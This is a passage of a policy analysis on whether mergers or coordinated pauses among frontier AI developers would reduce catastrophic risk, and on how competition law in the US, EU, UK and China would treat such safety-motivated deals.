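State control might not make development more careful. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the current arrangement does.

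With only one developer, mistakes would also be harder to catch. If its researchers misunderstood why a model seemed safe, no competitor using other methods might notice. With several developers, a regulator can ask why one company found a problem in its tests and another did not. This variety is valuable when failures are small enough to learn from, but dangerous if the world could not recover from one. Having more independent developers makes it less likely that all of them fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. If each of five independent developers had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%.

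Users would also lose the benefits of competition, which forces companies to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. Forethought expects a single project to give other people less access to advanced AI, which would leave them with less power relative to the project. Customers who care about safety could no longer switch to a safer product.

Forethought says its judgement partly reflects its estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is less than 10%. Readers who think such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept the same arguments and still favour consolidation, but only if they also believed that a single project would greatly reduce the risk, which Forethought doubts.

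Most commercial mergers would have smaller effects on safety, both good and bad. If two of five developers merged, the other three could still expose the merged company's mistakes and offer customers an alternative, but they could also still race.

### Evidence from the developers' safety policies

Nobody can observe the same industry with five developers and with two, so the best evidence is what developers say and do about their competitors. The clearest case is Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

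The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it needs time to match competitors that all have strong safety measures. Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. This is close to the racing model, where the leader's safety depends on its lead.

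Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to competition, but also to ambiguous test results, slow action by government, and security standards that no company could meet alone. A company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. Still, Anthropic wrote the dependence on competitors into its policy, which is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview.

OpenAI's policy has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under both policies, the least careful developer can influence how careful the others are. A merger could therefore improve safety elsewhere in the industry if it put that developer under more cautious management, or reduce it if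 that developer's managers took charge of a cautious company.

Competition has also pushed safety standards up. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and the other two may have had other reasons, but a single developer would have had nobody to imitate or outdo. It's less clear how much these frameworks achieve, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary measures work in the long term.

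The record therefore supports the claim that competitors affect one another's safety promises, but it offers little basis for judging whether three developers would keep better promises than five.

### Merging American developers leaves the Chinese ones

A merger between American companies would end the race between them but not their race with China. Suppose the two leading developers are American, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, the best Chinese developer has a capability of 1.1, and enmity is 1. Before the merger, the lead is 0.1 and the racing model gives a 90% risk. If the Americans merge without becoming more capable, their lead over the Chinese developer is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If their combined chips and staff raise their capability to 1.7, the risk falls to 40%.

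China might respond by combining its own developers. If that brought them to 1.3, the risk would rise again, to 60% with the American company at 1.7 or 80% with it still at 1.5. The American merger would leave the risk higher than before only if China's response brought China within 0.1 of the leader.

Greater hostility toward the Chinese developer could also cancel the merger's benefit. If the two American developers minded each other's success only a quarter as much as they minded China's, a lead of 0.1 over the American competitor would allow the same safety level as a lead of 0.4 over the Chinese one, so the merger would not change the safety level.

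Forethought lists other effects that the formula leaves out. A merged developer might be slower because of bureaucracy and weaker innovation. Chinese agents might try harder to steal its models, or China might try to slow American development, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a lead, the merged company might not slow down, because officials who allowed the merger so that America could beat China would find it politically hard to let it. Companies would have good reason to make that argument about China, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise did when it used national security to defend its purchase of Juniper.

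National rivalry may also lead governments to accept more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who feared falling behind could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, and that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. An openly national project would probably alarm Beijing more than an ordinary merger between two companies. The difference would shrink if Washington had promoted the merger for strategic reasons.

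### What matters more than the number

Reducing enmity between developers can lower the risk more than reducing their number. In the racing model with five teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 45% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Merging the five teams into three would cut it only to 53%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. Part-ownership could have a similar effect, because a company that owns a share of its competitor loses less when the competitor wins.

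In Gan's model, a rule that binds every developer reduces the risk more than a merger does. If all three developers had to follow a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable, the dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Merging two of them would lower the chance only to 53%. If only one developer followed the limit, the chance would still be 57%, because the others would slow down only partly.

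The rule would have to cover speed as well as safety work. In the same model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but Gan expects it not to slow the race, since it covers safety controls and audits but not speed. These results leave out foreign competitors, so a limit that applied only to American developers might achieve much less.

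AI developers' finances also matter for safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups are probably under pressure to survive as well as to win the market. Merging with a richer company could relieve that pressure, but so could having patient investors.

Forethought thinks that how well AI projects are designed matters more than whether there is one or several. A well-designed single project might only train and test models, and be required to share them with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could remain independent but need an outside body's approval before training a much more capable model. Without such controls, a merged developer could use its larger lead to slow down, or use its extra computing power to go faster.

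## How merger law would treat a safety case for or against a merger

Competition authorities ask whether a merger will reduce competition, not whether it will make AI safer. Companies that wanted to merge for safety reasons would have to turn their case into an argument about competition, or find an official with the power to consider other factors. An authority that wanted to block a merger because it was dangerous would have the same difficulty.

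### Measuring concentration among AI developers

Authorities usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If six developers have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,150. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two companies' shares, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. If the two developers with 10% merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 2,350.

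Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. They also presume harm if the index rises by more than 100 points and the merged company has over 30% of the market, according to the Department of Justice. The 2010 guidelines required a rise of more than 200 points, to above 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson decided to keep the stricter 2023 version (Wohlleben, *The Structural Presumption*, 2025).

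| Developers that merge | Rise | Index afterwards | Presumption under the 2023 guidelines | Presumption under the 2010 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 100 | 2,250 | No | No |
| 10% and 10% | 200 | 2,350 | Yes | No |
| 30% and 5% | 300 | 2,450 | Yes | No |
| 20% and 10% | 400 | 2,550 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% and 25% | 1,500 | 3,650 | Yes | Yes |

The law firm O'Melveny notes that the 1,800 threshold covers practically any merger in a market of six or fewer companies. The agencies would therefore probably start from a presumption against any merger of two leading AI developers. The companies can rebut that presumption, and the guidelines do not bind judges.

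The presumption could disappear if officials counted models that anyone can download as part of the market. If such models had half the market, divided among many small suppliers, each developer's share in the example would halve. The six developers would then contribute about 540 to the index, and a merger of the two mid-sized ones would add 50, too little to trigger the presumption.

The index also measures sales rather than capability. A developer with a very powerful unreleased model may have a market share of zero, even though it could be the most important company in the race.

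### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a merger for the sake of safety. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

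Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, drop the promise. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one had the ring. His reasoning weighs against putting everything into one project, however careful. The old promise is still a useful test, because another developer could make the same one.

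The legal risk would depend on how OpenAI carried it out. Any company may leave a market by its own decision. As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, applies only to agreements. But in its charter, OpenAI expected to make agreements. A contract in which one competitor stops developing products and helps another looks like a restriction of output, which American judges may condemn as "illegal per se", without hearing any justification. In a merger case, judges look at the likely effects, so OpenAI's lawyers might well have advised a takeover instead.

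Suppose OpenAI had 30% of the market in the example and the safer project had 10%. The merger would raise the index by 600, to 2,750, and the merged company's share would be 40%, so the agencies would presume harm under both tests. If the project had 1%, the index would rise by 60 and the agencies would not presume harm. An agency could still argue that the merger removed a future competitor, and OpenAI would find that hard to deny after declaring that the project would probably build AGI within two years.

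Delay could defeat the merger's purpose even if regulators eventually approved it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper settled with the Justice Department 17 months after signing their merger agreement. A wait that long would use up most of the charter's two years. An in-depth European review could take seven months after filing.

The companies would also have to remain independent competitors during the review. In January 2025, three American oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for combining too early, after a buyer halted the other company's drilling before the deal closed. OpenAI could have stopped its training runs during a review, but not on the buyer's instructions. Unless it was willing to stop on its own, both companies would keep competing during the period the charter was meant to cover.

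If American officials supported the merger, the FTC could end the waiting period early. The companies could also avoid much of the delay if OpenAI licensed its technology non-exclusively and let its staff move, as Inflection did with Microsoft. This could be the quickest way to help a safer project, though critics see such deals as a way to escape review, and the structure would not protect a promise to stop competing.

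### Why the usual defences would probably fail

Companies can defend a merger by showing that it would produce efficiencies, such as lower costs or better products. They generally have to prove that the gains are real, that they need the merger to achieve them, and that customers would benefit. Two AI developers might say that merging would let them combine their safety teams and test models for longer. An agency could reply that they can share much of their safety research without merging. It could also point out that economists' models of AI races differ on when having fewer developers reduces risk.

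A larger problem is that many of the people who would benefit are not customers. Suppose a merger costs customers $2 billion a year in higher prices but cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is $10 billion a year, well above the cost. But if customers would bear only a tenth of the damage, their share of the benefit is $1 billion, which is less than they lose in higher prices. American judges have generally refused to let benefits elsewhere excuse harm in the market under review. They would also want evidence that the merger would cut the risk by 0.1 points, and nobody has that evidence.

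The companies' strongest safety argument could count against them. If they say that the merger would let them release models more slowly, an agency will take that to mean that customers would get new products later, and slower innovation is one of the harms that merger review is meant to prevent.

The failing-firm defence covers a company that would leave the market anyway. In the United States, the company has to show that it will soon be unable to pay its debts, that it could not recover through bankruptcy, and that it has looked for a buyer whose purchase would do less harm to competition. A well-funded developer could not meet that test. A small, cautious developer that had run out of money for computing might meet it, but its buyer could be a careless competitor.

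OpenAI could have argued that if it was truly bound to stop competing when another project came close, the merger would remove a competitor that was leaving anyway. An agency would want proof that OpenAI would keep the promise without the merger. Otherwise, any company could justify a takeover by saying it had planned to quit.

Companies might also argue that safety is part of a product's quality. This argument works best for failures that hurt customers, such as leaked data or an AI agent that deletes files. The argument that competition itself makes AI dangerous is much weaker in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. Felstead recounts that the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman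 Act". The case was about an agreement, but its reasoning probably applies to mergers too.

Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. That seems more likely if the danger is specific and well documented, for example if a model has helped testers design a weapon. General fears about racing would give a judge little evidence to assess.

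British and Chinese law leave more room for a safety case. British ministers can add public-interest grounds to the merger law with Parliament's approval, as they did for financial stability in 2008. A minister could add AI safety, then approve a merger despite the CMA's findings on competition, or block one that the CMA would have cleared. China's SAMR can already clear a merger that harms competition if it is in the public interest, but the European Commission cannot.

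In the United States, the practical way to use a safety case for a merger would be to persuade officials not to sue. HPE's settlement suggests that this can work when companies have a security argument and access to senior people. But a state could still sue, and a judge would then apply the ordinary test for mergers.

### Blocking a merger to keep a cautious developer

The argument about quality is more useful to an authority that wants to block a merger. Suppose hospitals and banks buy from one developer because it tests its models more thoroughly, and a less careful competitor wants to acquire that developer. The merger would take away the option those customers prefer and remove a reason for the remaining developers to improve their testing.

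Privacy provides a precedent. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it accepted that privacy could matter to the extent that customers saw it as an important part of quality. In an AI merger, officials could look for customers who had changed supplier over safety, or for internal documents in which the buyer planned better safety tests to match its competitor.

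But this covers only the kinds of safety that customers pay for. A hospital may care a great deal about wrong diagnoses and hardly at all about whether the same model could help someone steal another company's data. Safety researchers worry most about catastrophe, but if no customer chooses a developer for its precautions against it, the merger does not reduce competition over those precautions, and the authority has no case on that ground.

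The cautious developer may also be too small for the presumption to apply. If it had 5% of the market in the example and the buyer had 10%, the index would rise by exactly 100, just short of the threshold. The authority would then need direct evidence that the smaller company had an unusual influence on its competitors.

An authority seldom needs a safety argument to block a merger between larger developers, because concentration alone may be enough. On that ground, it would block a merger whether it put a careless company in charge of a careful one or the careful company in charge of the careless one. Which company's managers end up in control has no effect on the concentration index, though it could matter more for safety than anything else about the deal.

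### Attaching safety conditions

An authority could instead clear a merger and ask for promises about safety. Its legal position is strongest when a promise replaces something the merger would remove.

| Condition | Link to competition | Who could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights to a set standard | Weak, unless a theft would also expose other companies' secrets | Security auditors | Attackers improve faster than the standard |
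| Let independent experts test each model before release | Moderate, if the two developers had competed on safety | Private evaluators or a government institute | Someone has to decide which result stops a release |
| Give outside researchers access to models | Stronger, if they include competitors or companies that sell safety tools | The researchers, who can complain | The company can make access slow or limited |

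The European Commission can ask only for conditions that solve a competition problem, and companies can challenge the Commission in court. American agencies have more freedom in practice, because companies that want to close a deal may agree to promises that no judge would have ordered. The FTC's settlement with Omnicom, for example, went as far as restricting political boycotts by advertisers. An AI developer would probably accept a safety condition too, especially if the condition required something the developer already did.

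That freedom also creates a risk, because officials who can demand safety tests that have little to do with competition can also demand other things, including changes to a model's output on politics. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) makes a similar point about agreements between competitors, warning that once agencies accept one benefit unrelated to competition, they could consider "myriad" others.

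Competition authorities would need outside help to monitor these promises, because few of their staff can test AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic offered independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Either company could withdraw its offer, but a merger condition could make it binding.

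The history of such promises is discouraging. In 2010, the US Justice Department let the concert promoter Live Nation merge with Ticketmaster on the condition that it not retaliate against venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019, the department extended that condition, saying the company had repeatedly violated it. In 2024, the department sued to break the company up. These violations were fairly easy to detect because a venue notices when a promoter takes its concerts elsewhere. If an AI developer quietly shortened its safety tests, there might be no victim to notice until something went wrong.

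AI also changes quickly. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold during a two-year condition. If an authority specified particular tests, they would soon be outdated. If it required "appropriate" tests, it and the company would be left to argue over what that meant, much as they can over "fair and reasonable" supply terms. The Mellanox case is also a warning that an authority can use a vague, long-lasting promise as leverage years later.

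### Agreements to slow down without merging

Developers could also cooperate on safety without merging. In *AI & antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under EU competition law and concluded that several could breach the ban on agreements that restrict competition (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union).

Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the American risk depends on the strength of the commitment. In the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

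A company that decides for itself whether to pause takes little legal risk but has little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement is more likely to hold but may be illegal per se. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

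American companies say that this risk already deters them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said that antitrust concerns had kept its members from ever discussing how to counter Chinese companies that copy American models' capabilities by training on those models' output. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject, and companies may find antitrust law a convenient excuse. But a company that lost a private antitrust lawsuit would owe three times the damage it had caused, so its lawyers have good reason to be careful.

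The question became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down and asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that they could discuss safety. Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Such statements show that the companies wanted similar things but don't prove that they agreed to act together.

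In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). In competition terms, this is an agreement among rivals to limit the quality of their products. On Felstead's analysis, it could be illegal per se unless the government imposed the limits. In that case, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

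The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would create an exemption for two kinds of cooperation on dangers such as weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. Companies could exchange information and assistance. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they notified the Justice Department first. They would have to prove good faith and show that reducing these dangers was the "exclusive purpose". The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall. It would have to keep the notices secret, so the public might never learn that developers had agreed to hold back a model.

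The bill would cover only part of OpenAI's old promise. Stopping its own development could qualify, but helping another company build AGI would probably fail the bill's test because it also serves a commercial purpose, even though the bill's definition of assistance includes hardware and staff. A merger would be even less likely to qualify, because the bill does not mention mergers and few companies combine exclusively for safety.

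Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Officials have been sceptical. Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That suspicion is reasonable, since a pause would protect the companies that were ahead when it began.

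Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026. Guidance would reassure companies about federal lawsuits but would not stop consumers or states from suing. In cybersecurity, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014, but Congress still needed to pass an exemption the following year.

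An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. Constantin notes that the EU's only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. European law also does not allow agreements that eliminate competition in a substantial part of a market, which a pause by every leading developer might do.

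Britain has a more promising model in the CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA is willing to count benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. Applying the same approach to AI would solve much of the problem of harm to outsiders, but the CMA has not extended the guidance to AI safety.

Two developers that agree to pause for six months may break competition law, however good their reasons, but if they are allowed to merge, the combined company can pause for as long as it likes. The law is therefore more lenient toward a permanent merger of two companies than toward a temporary pause by all developers, although in Gan's model a common limit reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than a merger did.

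### Whether a rival state would block a safety merger

China would have little power over a merger of two American developers with no Chinese sales, whatever their motive. It would have more power if the safer project belonged to a company with a large Chinese business, or if the merger included a chip supplier.

Beijing's interest would depend on what it expected the merged company to do. If the company slowed down, Chinese developers would have time to catch up, and China would face less danger from an American accident. If the company used its combined chips and staff to speed up, China would fall further behind. If Chinese officials regard the second outcome as twice as bad as the first is good, they should oppose the merger unless they think the chance of a slowdown is more than two in three.

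The companies would struggle to convince Chinese officials. To win support in Washington, the companies would be tempted to say that the merger would help America beat China, and Chinese officials would hear that too. A verifiable commitment to slow down might reassure Beijing, but it would weaken the case in Washington.

SAMR might prefer to impose conditions rather than block the merger. It could require the merged company to share its safety research, which might benefit everyone. It could also require guaranteed access to the company's models, in line with its usual supply conditions. But if the US then restricted exports of those models, as it did for 18 days in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the company could, like Nvidia, be unable to obey both governments.

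The European Commission is the more likely foreign obstacle, and its objection might not be strategic. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An official who believes that would see no conflict between protecting competition and protecting the public, and could cite both as grounds for blocking a merger meant to improve safety.
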